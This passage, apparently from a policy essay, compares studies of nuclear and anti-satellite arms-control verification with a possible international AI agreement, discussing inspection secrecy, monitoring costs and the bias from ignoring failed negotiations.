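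### Comparison with Baker's findings

These studies support Baker's finding that secrecy was one of the most persistent concerns in nuclear negotiations. They also help explain why negotiators put so much effort into measures such as warhead covers, which can make an agreement possible.

Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted IAEA inspectors because nuclear plants are isolated from everything else, which would make nuclear inspections a weaker precedent for AI. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security concerns. A large data centre, by contrast, may serve banks, hospitals and the army at once. Baker cites inspections near secret centrifuge designs as evidence that AI companies could accept inspectors, but inspecting a centrifuge hall reveals little about the rest of the country.

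The studies disagree about whether the expense of monitoring matters. Coe and Vaynman ignore it because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, this expense ends the agreement, and the security risk of inspections is not included. Baker found that nuclear negotiators worried about both. A model of AI agreements should probably include both, and the pause in Gan's example would then fail sooner.

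Baker recommends starting with a modest system and strengthening it, as the IAEA did, but in Gan's example the monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles within two years. The slow spread of the Additional Protocol suggests that strengthening a system can take much longer. Starting small may still be the only realistic option, but an AI agreement would have to be much easier to strengthen than the nuclear ones were.

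### Negotiations that failed

Databases of signed treaties leave out negotiations that failed. Of the four cases in the worked example above, such a database would include only the two that end in agreement. Someone who studied only the signed agreements would find that inspected states always tolerated enough access to deter cheating, and might conclude that the trade-off hardly matters.

The same bias affects the finding that riskier weapons get stricter verification. States may have abandoned talks on some dangerous weapons because they could not agree on strict checks. If those talks counted as cases with no verification, the gap of 13.97 points might shrink or disappear. Baker's conclusion that the strongest systems have worked well has a similar weakness, since it covers only systems that states were willing to accept.

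Two studies, one by Coe and Vaynman and the other by Vaynman and Volpe, reduce this bias by including failures, though they can't include talks that governments never started because the outcome looked hopeless. One of the failures they cover may be a closer precedent for AI than most signed treaties. Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials insisted that the shuttle would never serve as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.
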